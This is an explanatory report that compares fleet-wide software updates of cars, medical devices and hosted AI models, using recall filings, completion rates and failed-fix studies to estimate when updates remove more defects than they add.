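# Does updating a whole fleet of deployed AI fix problems faster than it creates new ones?

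## Recalls, fleet-wide updates and the records they leave

A recall is a formal campaign to correct or remove a product that is unsafe or breaks a rule. For decades, the remedy (the repair, replacement or update that a recall offers) was nearly always physical. A mechanic swapped a part, or the customer sent the product back. Many products now run on software that the maker can rewrite after the sale, so the remedy may be only a new version of the code. An over-the-air (OTA) update delivers that code by network, without a visit to a workshop. A single OTA update can change a whole fleet, meaning all the units in use that run the same software, whether they are cars, infusion pumps or sessions of one AI model.

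An update can reach a whole fleet within days, whether it is sound or faulty. Whether updating deployed AI removes problems faster than it creates them therefore depends on how often updates fix the fault they target, how often they break something else, and how long it takes anyone to notice. Public evidence on these points is thin for AI models, and much of it comes from accounts their makers chose to publish. Cars and medical devices have a longer and more orderly history. US law requires their makers to file documents about recalls, and regulators put many of them online, so there is a public record of what happened after a maker changed a product already in use.

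The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) logged 997 recalls in 2025. Of these, 891 were vehicle recalls, covering 29.3 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). Recalls that makers remedied partly or fully by over-the-air update covered 4.4 million vehicles in 2025, down from 6.8 million in 2024.

### How a vehicle recall runs

The manufacturer normally starts a recall. The U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* requires a manufacturer to notify the government and the owners when it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety, or when a vehicle fails a federal safety standard. The government can also investigate, reach its own decision and order a recall, but much of its influence is less formal. NHTSA counts the recalls it influenced separately. In 2025 these were only 102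 of the 891 vehicle recalls, but they covered 14.8 million vehicles, about half of all vehicles recalled.

The maker must send NHTSA a defect report within five working days of its decision. The industry calls this a Part 573 report, after the part of the federal regulations that prescribes it. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) lists the contents: which vehicles the recall covers and how they differ from similar ones left out, how many there are, what percentage of them the maker thinks have the defect, what the defect is and what risk it poses, and how the maker plans to remedy it. The maker can send some of this information later if it is not yet available.

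For a defect, the report must also include a chronology of the events that led to the decision, with the dates when warranty claims and field reports were received. This is the most useful part for anyone studying updates because, if an earlier update caused the fault, readers may be able to work out the detection time, which is the time between the release of a faulty update and its maker's recognition of the fault. However, the five days start only when the maker reaches its decision, so a report filed on time can still follow months of complaints.

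The maker must then write to owners by first-class mail within 60 days of the report, whether or not it has a remedy. If it has none, it sends an interim letter and then a second one when the remedy is ready. Many of these letters don't reach the owners. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) cites one manufacturer's finding that around 45 percent of owners with open recalls might not have been receiving notices.

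Carmakers must send owners a recall letter even though an over-the-air (OTA) fix does not depend on it. Adam Raviv, a former chief counsel of NHTSA, points out that owners may learn of an OTA recall well after their car has received the fix. In 2024, Tesla corrected a tire-pressure warning fault in about 700,000 vehicles before the formal notice went out, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *【网通社快报】美国NHTSA推进车辆召回机制改革，将OTA升级作为提升修复率核心路径* (2026). The same article reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said at a summit in November 2026 that the agency regulates OTA recalls like any others but is looking at more flexible forms of notice. The agency set December 5 as the deadline for public comments.

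After the letters go out, the maker reports progress for eight consecutive quarters and then once a year for three years, a schedule that Congress wrote into the statute in 2021. (The regulation, as FindLaw prints it, has six quarters.) For example, NHTSA (2026) posted a file on a Toyota recall of 591,377 vehicles over instrument panel failures. Owner notification began on December 5, 2025. Toyota's first report, in January, listed 8,951 vehicles as remedied, and its second, in April, listed 142,076. The reports also list about 8,000 vehicles that Toyota could not reach or had removed from the count.

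From such figures NHTSA computes a completion rate, which NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) defines as follows:

Completion rate = 100 × vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

The Toyota recall was about 24 percent complete in April, with or without the deductions. Vehicles counted as "remedied" include those that a dealer inspected and found to need no repair, and those returned to inventory. To compare recalls of different ages, NHTSA generally uses the figure from the fifth quarterly report. It also weights its averages by the number of vehicles, which can change the result. Fiat Chrysler fixed all of roughly 700 vehicles in one 2020 recall and 86 percent of roughly 3,000 in another. The average of the two is 89 percent with weighting and 93 percent without. Across vehicle recalls begun between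 2012 and 2022, the weighted average was about 66 percent.

### How a medical device recall runs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees device recalls under different rules and terms. Its regulations define a recall as "a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product" that the agency considers in violation of the law and would take legal action against. A removal means taking the device away from where people use it, for repair, relabeling, inspection or destruction elsewhere. A correction addresses the problem without moving the device. New software for a hospital's infusion pumps is usually a correction, so a recalled pump may stay on the ward.

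As with cars, the maker of a medical device usually acts first. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) describes device recalls as voluntary, with an FDA order as a rare last resort. A firm that is correcting or removing devices to reduce a risk to health must report to the FDA within ten working days of starting. The firm tells its customers, often hospitals and distributors, and checks whether they have acted.

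The FDA then grades the recall by how dangerous the product is. Class I means there is a reasonable probability that using the device will cause serious harm or death. Class II means any harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, or the chance of serious harm is remote. Class III means the product is unlikely to harm health. The FDA also sorts the devices themselves into classes, but in that system Class III is for the riskiest devices.

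Device recalls also carry a root-cause code, which has no close equivalent in vehicle recalls. Chen and colleagues used openFDA, the agency's public database, to examine recalls of devices cleared through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They found 42 root-cause codes. Most concern things like packaging, labels or materials. Six concern software, and two of those, "software design change" and "software change control", suggest that a change to working software went wrong.

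The analysis behind these codes comes mainly from the manufacturer, and the FDA checks that the reasoning makes sense. More than a fifth of the recalls of AI-enabled devices in the study had no conclusion yet and carried the code "under investigation by firm". OpenFDA has no filter for software problems, so Chen and colleagues had to search several text fields for the word "software". This search will miss software faults that the firm coded and described in other terms, and it will pick up recalls in which software is only part of the product's name.

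### What an update to a hosted AI model changes

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's computers, and people use it over the internet through a chat page, an app or a programming interface. Several parts make up what users see as one product, and the provider can change any of them separately.

The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets, and they determine how likely the model is to produce each possible next fragment of text. Changing them takes further training or a switch to another model. An employee can edit the system prompt in minutes. It is a page or more of standing instructions, on things like tone, permitted topics and tool use, that the provider places before the user's words.

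Safety filters are programs separate from the main model, often smaller AI models, that check the user's request or the model's answer and block some of them. If the provider tightens a filter, the product will refuse more requests even though the main model hasn't changed. The serving software cuts the text into fragments, sends each request to a suitable machine, runs the calculation at a chosen numerical precision and picks each next fragment from the probabilities that the model produces. A bug in this software can make a good model give bad answers. The product's name may stay the same through all of these changes, so a user who notices a difference has little way of telling which part caused it.

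An over-the-air update has to reach each car separately because each car holds its own copy of the software. The car must have a connection, and it usually has to be parked while the new version installs. Users of a hosted model hold no copy, so once the provider has switched its servers to a new version, every user's next request runs on it. No user can miss the update the way a car owner can miss a repair by never bringing the car in. A provider can choose to move a small share of the traffic first, but the technology does not require it.

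Fleet-wide updates don't reach every deployed model. Developers who build on a model can often choose a dated version and stay on it until the provider retires it, though the provider may still change the filters or the serving software. The maker of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can publish a better version but cannot install it on other people's machines, just as a carmaker cannot remotely update an unconnected car.

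### What is missing from the records

Stanford CIS (2024), a center at Stanford University that studies technology law, explains that an OTA update that corrects a safety defect is a recall, but many other OTA updates are not. The maker decides which updates are recalls, at least at first. In late September 2021, Tesla updated its Autopilot driver-assistance software to recognize parked emergency vehicles better, and it did not file a recall. Morris (2021) reported in *Fortune* that NHTSA then wrote to Tesla, saying that any maker whose OTA update mitigates a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk must file one. If NHTSA had not been watching, the update would have been recorded as an ordinary improvement. Raviv advises makers to lean toward calling a doubtful update a recall, because regulators may see it differently in hindsight. That is sensible legal advice, but it means the number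 of OTA recalls partly reflects how cautious each company's lawyers are.

Repairs outside the recall system do leave some records. The early-warning rule that NHTSA adopted in *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) also covers customer satisfaction campaigns, in which a maker offers a repair without declaring a safety defect. Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026) cites the company Recall Masters, which counted 223 voluntary campaigns and 447 NHTSA recalls in 2025. The recall figure is about half of NHTSA's own total for vehicles, so the company must be counting something narrower, and its figure for voluntary campaigns is best read as a sign that they are common.

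Other faults leave no record. An owner may restart the car and forget the fault, or a hospital may work around a glitch in a pump. A maker may also release a bad update, notice within a week and replace it before anyone has decided that there was a safety defect. OTA delivery makes this last case more likely, so the records are probably least complete for the updates that most resemble those of AI models.

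Where a recall file exists, its repair counts come from the maker. NHTSA writes that it is "unable to verify" how many vehicles manufacturers have remedied, and it cannot independently check the deductions for scrapped, stolen or exported vehicles. Errors in those deductions distort the completion rate. If a maker recalls 10,000 vehicles, fixes 6,000 and writes off 1,000 as gone, the rate is 6,000 out of 9,000, or 67 percent. If half of the written-off vehicles are still on the road, the true rate is 63 percent. Such errors are plausible because NHTSA describes the data on scrapped vehicles as inconsistent from state to state. Makers also report one total per recall, without separating models or model years, so a software fix that installed well on one generation of hardware and badly on another would show up only as a middling average.

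Unlike the FDA, NHTSA does not grade recalls by severity. A wrong tire-pressure label and a brake failure each count as one recall, and the descriptions of both may include the word "crash." The agency keeps a list of "high risk" recalls, which includes any recall with an over-the-air remedy, any involving air bags and any that repeats an earlier recall. Staff use the list to decide where to focus their monitoring, and it does not measure how dangerous a defect was.

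The largest gap in recall files is the total number of updates released. Without it, the files cannot give a failure rate per update, and they record only some of the faulty updates. Suppose a maker has filed three recalls for faults that its own updates caused. One in ten of its updates went badly wrong if it released 30 over the same period, but only one in a thousand if it released 3,000. Makers do not have to give the total in either the Part 573 report or the quarterly report.

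Recall files can support a narrower calculation: the share of recalls with a software remedy that led to a repeat recall. A repeat recall is a later recall of the same units because the first remedy failed, was incomplete, never reached them or caused a new fault. The files contain both counts needed for this calculation. The result will still tend to be too low, because a maker that quietly fixed a bad remedy with another update may never have filed a second time.

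## How to measure whether updates remove more defects than they add

Suppose a maker releases an update to fix one known defect. Let *s* be the chance that the update fixes the defect, and let *r* be the average number of new defects it adds. The expected number of defects changes by *r* − *s*, so it falls only if *r* is below *s*.

A patch that fails to fix a flaw and a patch that adds a new one look alike from outside, since both lead to another update. Qi, Li and Wang (2026) distinguish the two in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, a study of security flaws that took several patches to fix. Some first patches left part of the flaw in place, which lowers *s*. Others introduced a new bug, which raises *r*. One of these added a faulty check that rejected most valid device names and created a denial-of-service flaw, which can make a system unusable.

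### How many updates it takes to clear one defect

A maker also has to clean up after its own bad updates. Let *U* be the average number of updates needed to clear one defect, including any new defects that appear along the way. The maker always needs the first update. With probability 1 − *s* the original defect survives it and needs another *U* updates. The first update also leaves *r* new defects on average, and each of those needs *U* updates too. So:

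*U* = 1 + (1 − *s*)*U* + *rU*

Solving for *U* gives:

*U* = 1 / (*s* − *r*), as long as *r* is below *s*

For example, if *s* = 0.87 and updates never add defects, clearing a defect takes 1/0.87, or about 1.15 updates. If one update in twenty adds a defect (*r* = 0.05), it takes 1/0.82, or about 1.22, which is only slightly more. The number of updates rises steeply as *r* gets close to *s*, reaching about 2.7 at *r* = 0.5 and about 14 at *r* = 0.8. The maker never catches up if *r* is 0.87 or higher.

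The formula assumes that new defects are as easy to fix as old ones, and that someone eventually finds them. It also assumes that every update targets a known defect, but many don't. An update that only adds features fixes no defects, so any defect it introduces adds to the total. Measuring whether a whole fleet is getting better requires including those updates.

In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues describe cases in which fixing one regression (something that worked before an update and fails after it) causes a second, and fixing that one may cause a third.

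Beale (2026) uses a more general version of the formula in *Security Fix Dynamics*, a study of the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Claude models did the data analysis. If the average fix leads to *R* later fixes and changes μ lines of code, the total work per bug is μ/(1 − *R*) lines. Setting *R* = (1 − *s*) + *r* and counting updates instead of lines turns this into 1/(*s* − *r*). The general version is useful because most records give only *R*; they show that a second fix was necessary, but not whether the first one failed or caused a new problem. The repeat-recall rate for vehicles has the same limitation.

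In practice, repair work becomes a problem for the maker well before *R* reaches 1, even though in theory the chain of fixes always ends if *R* is below 1. In Beale's scenarios, faster bug-finding raises *R* and also turns up more first-time bugs. By the time *R* reaches 0.4, the repair work is about nine times its historical level.

### Why a count of defects is not enough

A count of faults gives the same weight to one that lasts an afternoon and one that lasts three years. Users care about harm, which depends on how severe a fault is, how many units have it and for how long.

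Suppose that an over-the-air update reaches the fleet *D* days sooner than the alternative, which might be a workshop repair or the same update after longer testing. If the old defect does *h* units of harm per vehicle per day, the early cure saves *hD* per vehicle. Now suppose that a new fault is *k* times as harmful per day and stays in the field for *L* days. It costs *khL* per vehicle, and an update that adds *r* such faults on average costs *rkhL*. The saving and the cost are equal when:

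*r* = *D* / (*k* × *L*)

This is the break-even *r*. When *r* is lower, the early update does less harm than waiting would. The break-even value does not depend on the harm rate *h*, or on the number of vehicles if the same ones have both faults.

For example, suppose the fix arrives 200 days sooner and a new fault is ten times as dangerous as the old one (*k* = 10). If the maker removes the new fault in 5 days, the break-even *r* is 200/(10 × 5) = 4. If removal takes 100 days, it is 200/(10 × 100) = 0.2, which is twenty times lower. These inputs are illustrative, and *k* in particular will usually be a matter of judgment, but the example shows how much the break-even depends on the time the new fault stays in the field.

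The two measures can also conflict. At *r* = 3 the maker adds more defects than it fixes, yet users are better off with the updates if every new defect is gone within 5 days. The defect count falls at *r* = 0.3, but updating does more harm than waiting if new defects last 100 days.

Several things make the simple formula too generous to the early update:

- **The cure may fail.** The saving then has to be multiplied by *s*. With *s* = 0.87, the break-even of 4 becomes about 3.5.
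- **The old defect may affect few units.** The update still goes to the whole fleet. If the old defect is present in 5 percent of the fleet and the new fault in every unit, the break-even falls from 4 to 0.2, or from 0.2 to 0.01.
- **A rollback brings back the old defect.** The figure of 4 assumes that the maker removes the new fault and keeps the cure. If the maker has to return the fleet to the earlier version, and then needs 60 days to produce a corrected one, the gain shrinks from 200 days to 140. If every release went that way, the break-even would be 2.8.
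- **Simultaneous failures can do extra harm.** When one infusion pump fails, a nurse can borrow another. That doesn't work if every pump in the hospital took the same bad update overnight.

A staged rollout exposes fewer units to a new fault if the trial group is large enough for the fault to show up.

How often each defect causes trouble also matters. A 1984 analysis of software maintenance in IBM's research journal modeled each defect as causing problems at its own rate, and allowed for fixes that introduce new errors. Most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a relatively small number of defects that caused trouble often, and users tended to hit those early in the life of the code. For most defects found later, the typical user seemed better off installing the fix only after the problem occurred. Owners of a product that updates over the air often can't make that choice,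 since the maker may bundle fixes for rare and common defects and send them to everybody.

### How often fixes fail in ordinary software

Researchers have counted failed fixes in ordinary software for decades. These historical figures don't transfer directly to cars or AI models, but they give a sense of plausible values for *s* and *r*.

The best-known figures come from a 2011 paper by Yin, Yuan and colleagues. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and one commercial operating system. At least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. If each incorrect fix needs one more fix, and those fail at the same rate, clearing a bug takes between 1.17 and 1.32 fixes on average. Fixes for difficult bugs were wrong much more often, with 39 percent incorrect for concurrency bugs, which arise when processes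 running at the same time interfere with each other. Familiarity with the code probably matters too, since developers who had never worked on the files wrote 27 percent of the incorrect fixes.

Yin and colleagues' main figure combines fixes that failed with fixes that caused new problems. Beale cites Li and Paxson, who estimated the two separately. They examined more than 4,000 security fixes in 682 open-source projects and estimated that about 7 percent were incomplete and about 5 percent caused a regression. If we take these as *s* = 0.93 and *r* = 0.05, the result is about 1.14 fixes per flaw. Beale also cites Jones's industry-wide estimate that about 7 percent of repairs introduce new defects.

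Beale's figures are lower. Linux developers usually tag a fix with the name of the earlier change it repairs, so Beale could count how many later fixes each fix attracted. About 71,000 fixes written between 2018 and 2023 attracted an average of 0.024 later fixes each within 30 days, 0.052 within 180 days and 0.076 within two years. These are minimum figures, since the count misses any follow-up without a tag. Beale's sample includes all tagged fixes, whereas Yin and colleagues looked only at fixes for bugs found after release, so the difference doesn't show that fixes have improved since 2011. The rate in Beale's data was flat from 2018 to 2023.

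The measured value of *r* also depends on how long one counts follow-ups. Counting for only a month would have found less than a third of those that turned up within two years, so any figure for *r* needs a time window.

Larger fixes have more follow-ups. In Beale's data, fixes of one or two lines averaged 0.023 follow-ups within two years, and fixes of 41 to 80 lines averaged 0.226. The number of follow-ups grows more slowly than the size of the fix, roughly as size to the power 0.7. The median kernel fix is only six or seven lines long, and Beale warns against extending the pattern beyond a few hundred lines, so these rates are a poor guide to a large vehicle update. They are an even worse guide to a retrained AI model, in which billions of weights may change at once.

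Some studies found much higher rates, though in less typical samples. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2020) examined 100 random fixes for neural-network code from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and found that 29 percent introduced a new bug. Nobody had to test these fixes before posting them. *An Empirical Study on Real Bug Fixes from Solidity Smart Contract Projects* (2022) covers 3,259 bug-fix changes to smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. In most of the 14 categories of bug, new bugs outnumbered fixed ones. Here *r* appears to exceed *s*, but automated tools counted the bugs, and the developers may not have been trying to fix the bugs those tools flag.

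*RippleGUItester* (2026) reports that 12.2 percent of all changes to the Firefox browser (11,910 changes), including new features, introduced new bugs after passing automated tests and code review. The true share is probably higher, because some bugs go unnoticed and developers don't always trace a bug to the change that caused it.

Companies' own reports are in the same range or worse. Google's DORA research program surveys software professionals every year, and its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on nearly 5,000 responses. Respondents estimated what percentage of their changes or releases degrade the service and then need a remedy, such as a rollback or an urgent patch. The most common answer, from 26 percent of respondents, was between 8 and 16 percent. About 38 percent gave a higher figure. Respondents made these rough estimates from memory and counted only failures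 bad enough to need a remedy. DORA also found that teams using more AI released more changes and had less stable releases.

### How long a new fault stays in the field

The break-even calculation depends heavily on *L*, and there are two very different estimates of it for ordinary software. In DORA's survey, 21.3 percent of respondents said they generally restore service within an hour of a failed change, and 56.5 percent within a day. About 15 percent need more than a week. With the earlier illustrative numbers (a fix 200 days sooner, a new fault ten times as dangerous), a fault that lasts one day gives a break-even *r* of 20, so almost any update would be worth releasing early.

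But those times apply to failures that someone has noticed. For bugs in general, *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average*, on the Linux news site It's FOSS, reports an analysis by Jenny Guanni Qu of about 125,000 kernel bugs, which took an average of 2.1 years to find and 20.7 years at the longest. With 2.1 years in the same example, the break-even *r* drops to about 0.026, or one new fault in every 38 updates. Most of the failure rates above are higher than that. The comparison is too harsh in one respect, since a bug that nobody notices for two years usually does little harm per day, so *k* should be lower. Security flaws are an exception because they can do no harm for years and then a great deal once an attacker finds them.

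How long faults stay hidden also depends on how hard people look for them. As AI tools for finding bugs spread through 2026, the rate at which developers fixed kernel code more than six months old rose rapidly. Beale estimates that it had reached about three times the historical rate by the third quarter. The rate at which defects were found in earlier fixes rose by about the same factor as in other code, even though the fixes themselves hadn't changed. If the higher rate lasted and there were enough bugs left to find, the average fix would need 0.17 follow-up fixes within five years, up from 0.09.

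By contrast, new fixes from the middle of 2026 attracted only 0.010 to 0.014 follow-ups each within 30 days, about half the 2025 figure. Beale can't yet tell whether these fixes are better, perhaps because AI helped to write or check many of them, or whether people were busy with old code and hadn't looked at the new. Over the same period, the share of older-code fixes with a recorded test fell from 12 to 7 percent, which is a reason not to assume that the new fixes are better.

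## How long vehicle software fixes take to reach the fleet

The time an over-the-air (OTA) update saves depends on how long a workshop recall takes. The time a car spends with a known fault has three parts: from the first sign of trouble to the recall decision, from that decision to an available remedy, and from then until someone installs the remedy, which never happens for some cars. OTA delivery can speed up installation and leave fewer cars unrepaired, but it doesn't help a company decide sooner that a fault is dangerous.

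### How fast recalls go in general

NHTSA examined 3,297 light-vehicle recalls that began between 2010 and 2022. By the fifth quarter of reporting, the major makers had remedied 61 percent of the vehicles. The annual figure ranged from 52 percent for 2015 to 69 percent for 2022.

Makers fixed roughly 80 percent of the vehicles when they had a remedy ready within 60 days of filing their report, and roughly 50 percent when the remedy took a year. Delay probably discourages some owners, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The period includes the Takata air bag recalls, which covered cars up to 20 years old and ran into a long shortage of parts. Mercedes-Benz fixed 12 percent of the vehicles in its Takata recalls and 70 percent in its other recalls.

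NHTSA found that 79 percent of vehicle recalls between 2021 and 2025 had a final remedy within two months. Those recalls covered only 53 percent of the recalled vehicles, so larger recalls tend to take longer. Software fixes should be faster because they don't require manufacturing a part, but someone still has to write and test the code for each version of the hardware. In May 2025 Ford reported a rear-camera software fault in about 1.08 million vehicles. It released the fix in phases by model and model year, and owners got an interim letter in June and a remedy letter in October, according to TruckCodex's *Recall 25V315000*.

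Recall completion is much lower for older vehicles. NHTSA puts it at 84 percent when the oldest vehicle in a recall is at most three years old. For older vehicles, one table in the 2025 study gives 34 percent at four to nine years and 63 percent at ten or more, but this contradicts the study's text, and the two labels have probably been swapped. The figures by model year are safer to rely on. For recalls that began in 2022, completion was about 40 percent when the oldest vehicles were 2015 models and about 80 percent when they were 2021 models.

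NHTSA considered thirteen possible predictors of recall completion, including age, maker and the delay before a remedy, but not the method of delivery. The study therefore can't show whether over-the-air (OTA) recalls have higher completion rates. The quarterly reports on individual recalls can give a partial answer.

### Two software recalls that needed a workshop

In January 2025 Honda recalled 294,612 Honda and Acura vehicles because wrong settings in the fuel-injection software could make the engine stall. According to Honda's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-031* (2025), the company noticed an odd trend on December 8, 2023, in data sent back by its cars. The supplier, Denso, reported a possible diagnostics problem the following April, but Honda did not identify stalling as a possible result until January 9, 2025. It decided on a recall a week later, 405 days after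 noticing the trend.

Honda began putting corrected software in new cars around the day of that decision, so a remedy was available almost immediately. It had collected its first evidence remotely, but owners had to take their cars to a dealer for the fix.

Mazda approved a recall of 31,488 CX-90 and CX-70 vehicles 595 days after the first field report that they could lose drive power because of faulty software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-815* (2024), Mazda received the field report on March 10, 2023, and approved the recall on October 25, 2024. NHTSA had contacted the company about complaints in January 2024.

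Mazda started putting improved software into new cars in June 2023, sixteen months before the recall decision. It changed the software again in January 2024 and that summer as it found other conditions that could trigger the fault. The recall includes cars built as late as June 2024, so the earlier versions evidently didn't fix every case. Cars already on the road had to wait for the recall and then for a dealer to update them. Mazda's *Warranty Information Safety and Emissions Recall 7024J* allows dealers 0.8 hours for the work and warns that Mazda will reject the claim if they miss any of the updates.

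Once repairs began, both recalls reached more than 90 percent of the affected vehicles by mid-2026. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V031* (2026) lists 125,366 Honda vehicles as remedied by the end of March 2025, two weeks after letters began going out to owners. Dealers had known about the recall for about two months by then, and the count includes vehicles returned to inventory, so many of the early repairs were probably on unsold cars. Honda's total reached 218,178 by mid-2025 and 276,362, or 94 percent, by mid-2026. Mazda's total, in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V815* (2026), rose from 8,978 at the end of 2024 to 30,388, or 97 percent, by mid-2026.

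These rates are far above the 61 percent average. The vehicles were all recent models, and both makers had a remedy ready almost immediately. Workshops can therefore be expected to do little better than this, which makes the two recalls a demanding standard for OTA updates.

### The same reports for over-the-air recalls

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls did too little to prevent misuse. Justia's *TESLA MODEL S 2013* records that the remedy was an over-the-air update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows 1,821,966 cars remedied in the first quarterly report and 2,007,492 in the eighth. Tesla also used an update for a July 2024 recall of 1,849,638 cars whose software might not detect an unlatched hood. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) shows 1,662,188 of those cars remedied in the first report and 1,836,632 in the eighth.

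Tesla's physical repairs are a useful comparison for its software fixes because the same company carries out both. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V276* (2025) follows one example for five quarters, a 2024 recall of 3,878 vehicles with an accelerator pedal that could become trapped. The table gives the percentage of all recalled vehicles, including any that were scrapped or exported, that the makers had listed as remedied.

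| Recall | Remedy | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 4 | Report 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, hood | OTA software | 89.9 | 97.7 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.9 |
| Tesla, Autopilot | OTA software | 89.7 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 98.1 | 98.4 |
| Mazda, drive power | Dealer software | 28.5 | 76.0 | 89.6 | 93.1 | 94.6 |
| Honda, engine stall | Dealer software | 42.6 | 74.1 | 85.3 | 89.8 | 92.0 |
| Tesla, pedal | Physical repair | 50.3 | 72.3 | 83.4 | 88.9 | 91.8 |

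The gap in repair rates between the Tesla hood recall and the Honda recall was widest early on. Their first reports both cover a little over two months from the day of filing, by which time Tesla had fixed 90 percent of its recalled cars and Honda 43 percent. By the fifth report, the gap had narrowed to 7 percentage points.

Joining the points for each recall with straight lines, starting from zero on the day of filing, gives a rough estimate of how long the average vehicle went without the fix. Over the first 17 months or so, the average was about 48 days for Tesla's hood recall, 129 for Mazda's and 135 for Honda's. OTA delivery therefore seems to save roughly 80 to 90 days per vehicle compared with a well-run workshop recall of new cars. The saving should be larger for older cars, whose owners seldom visit a dealer.

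If a new fault is ten times as dangerous as the old one and stays in the field for 5 days, the measured saving of 85 days justifies the early update as long as it adds fewer than 1.7 new faults on average. If the new fault stays for 100 days, the break-even limit drops to 0.085.

NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* advises against comparing completion rates across recalls or makers, because parts shortages and delays affect some of them. This matters less for software, which needs no parts, but owners and cars still differ. The pedal recall suggests that these differences don't explain the early gap, because it involved the same maker but progressed at about the same pace as Honda's and Mazda's recalls.

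### Whether OTA recalls reach 95 percent

Sellers and fan sites often give very high success rates for over-the-air (OTA) recalls. BASENOR's *98% of Tesla's 2025 Recalls Fixed OTA* (2026), for example, refers to a "98% resolution rate". The figure in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla leads with 99% of recalls resolved via OTA updates in 2024* is the share of recalled vehicles that were eligible for an update, whether or not they installed it. Of the 5,096,386 Tesla vehicles recalled that year, 99.23 percent were in recalls with a software remedy.

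The filings show completion rates above 95 percent for most large Tesla recalls. The hood recall passed 95 percent by its second report and the Autopilot recall by its third. A 2023 recall of 362,758 cars with Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta software was 96.5 percent complete after eight quarters. A smaller recall, over a low-brake-fluid warning, was 99.1 percent complete.

But the figure doesn't hold even for all of Tesla's recalls. A recall over a faulty seat-belt warning had reached 111,911 of 125,233 vehicles, or 89 percent, after seven quarters, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V376* (2026). This recall almost certainly had a software remedy, because it covered about three times as many vehicles as all of Tesla's 2024 recalls without a software remedy combined.

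Ford's completion rates are lower still. Its camera recall of 1.08 million vehicles, which owners could have fixed over the air or at a dealer, was 76 percent complete roughly a year after the filing, according to *Rearview camera image may not display*, a page that republishes NHTSA data. The phased release and wide range of models may have slowed that recall, but neither explains well the slow pace of a recall of 391 new Ford Explorers and Lincoln Aviators with another camera fault. VehicleFlaws' *Recall 24V801000* lists the same two remedies for those vehicles. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V801* (2025) shows the number repaired rising from 95 to 225 to 274, which is 70 percent after three quarters and slower than Honda's dealer-only recall.

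The reports don't separate the cars that updated themselves from the ones a dealer fixed, so it isn't clear how often Ford's over-the-air updates failed or went unused. The counts also include every recorded update, whether or not it worked, and Kelley Blue Book (2025) reported that Ford's system could log a failed installation as a success. A claim of 95 percent is reasonable for a typical large Tesla recall but can't be generalized to all over-the-air recalls.

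Even a very high repair rate can leave many cars without the fix. After two years, 23,728 cars in Tesla's Autopilot recall had no recorded fix, more than the 18,250 in Honda's much smaller recall. Some of the Teslas may no longer exist. Tesla reported no vehicles as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe for a fleet of two million that includes cars from 2013.

Workshop recalls can leave a far larger share of vehicles unrepaired. After six quarters, Ford had fixed only 260,051 of 1,889,110 vehicles with exterior trim that might come loose, or 14 percent. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V031* (2026) also lists 99,116 vehicles whose owners Ford could not reach. Federal law does not require owners to get recall repairs, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In older recalls, up to 30 percent of the unrepaired vehicles change owner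 or address every year, according to NHTSA. An over-the-air update doesn't need a current postal address, so it should have its greatest advantage among these vehicles, though few of the oldest can receive one.

### How many recalls can use an update

Most recalled vehicles still have no over-the-air (OTA) remedy. Dividing NHTSA's count of vehicles with a full or partial OTA remedy by all vehicles recalled gives 7 percent for 2021, 17 percent for 2022, 8 percent for 2023, 23 percent for 2024 and 15 percent for 2025. An industry count in Auto Remarketing's *Recalls down in 2024, but unrepaired vehicles remain a major issue* (2025) is higher, at 21 percent for 2023 and about a third for 2024. The industry count may use a looser definition of what an update can fix.

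A few very large recalls cause these swings. The trade site AutoSoftToday counted 39 software recalls in its *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup* (2026). Fifteen of them could use OTA updates, and those 15 covered 82 percent of the vehicles. One Ford recall of 4.4 million vehicles, over trailer lights and brakes, made up three quarters of the OTA total. Without it, the OTA share falls to 52 percent. BizzyCar's *Q2 2026 Recall Report* (2026) found that recalls in the second quarter were spread over a broader mix of defects.

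The share is much smaller when measured by number of recalls. An OTA remedy was an option in only about 6 percent of the 240 recalls of all kinds that AutoSoftToday lists up to early April. More than half of the software recalls still required a dealer, as Honda's and Mazda's had.

Tesla's share of the vehicles with an over-the-air (OTA) remedy fell from 75 percent in 2024 to 15 percent in 2025, when Ford's share was 54 percent. If Ford's completion rates don't change, the typical vehicle in an OTA recall will get its fix more slowly than Tesla's record suggests.

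### Fixes that arrive before the recall

Over-the-air updates also let a maker fix cars before it has decided whether to recall them. In July 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's 2023 Model 3 and Model Y after 12 reports of power steering failing once the car had come to a stop. Tesla released an update on October 19, 2023, 83 days after the investigation began. On January 16, 2025, nearly fifteen months after the update, it recalled 376,241 vehicles that had run software older than the 2023 release. By January 23, 99 percent of them already had the new version, Automotive Dive reported.

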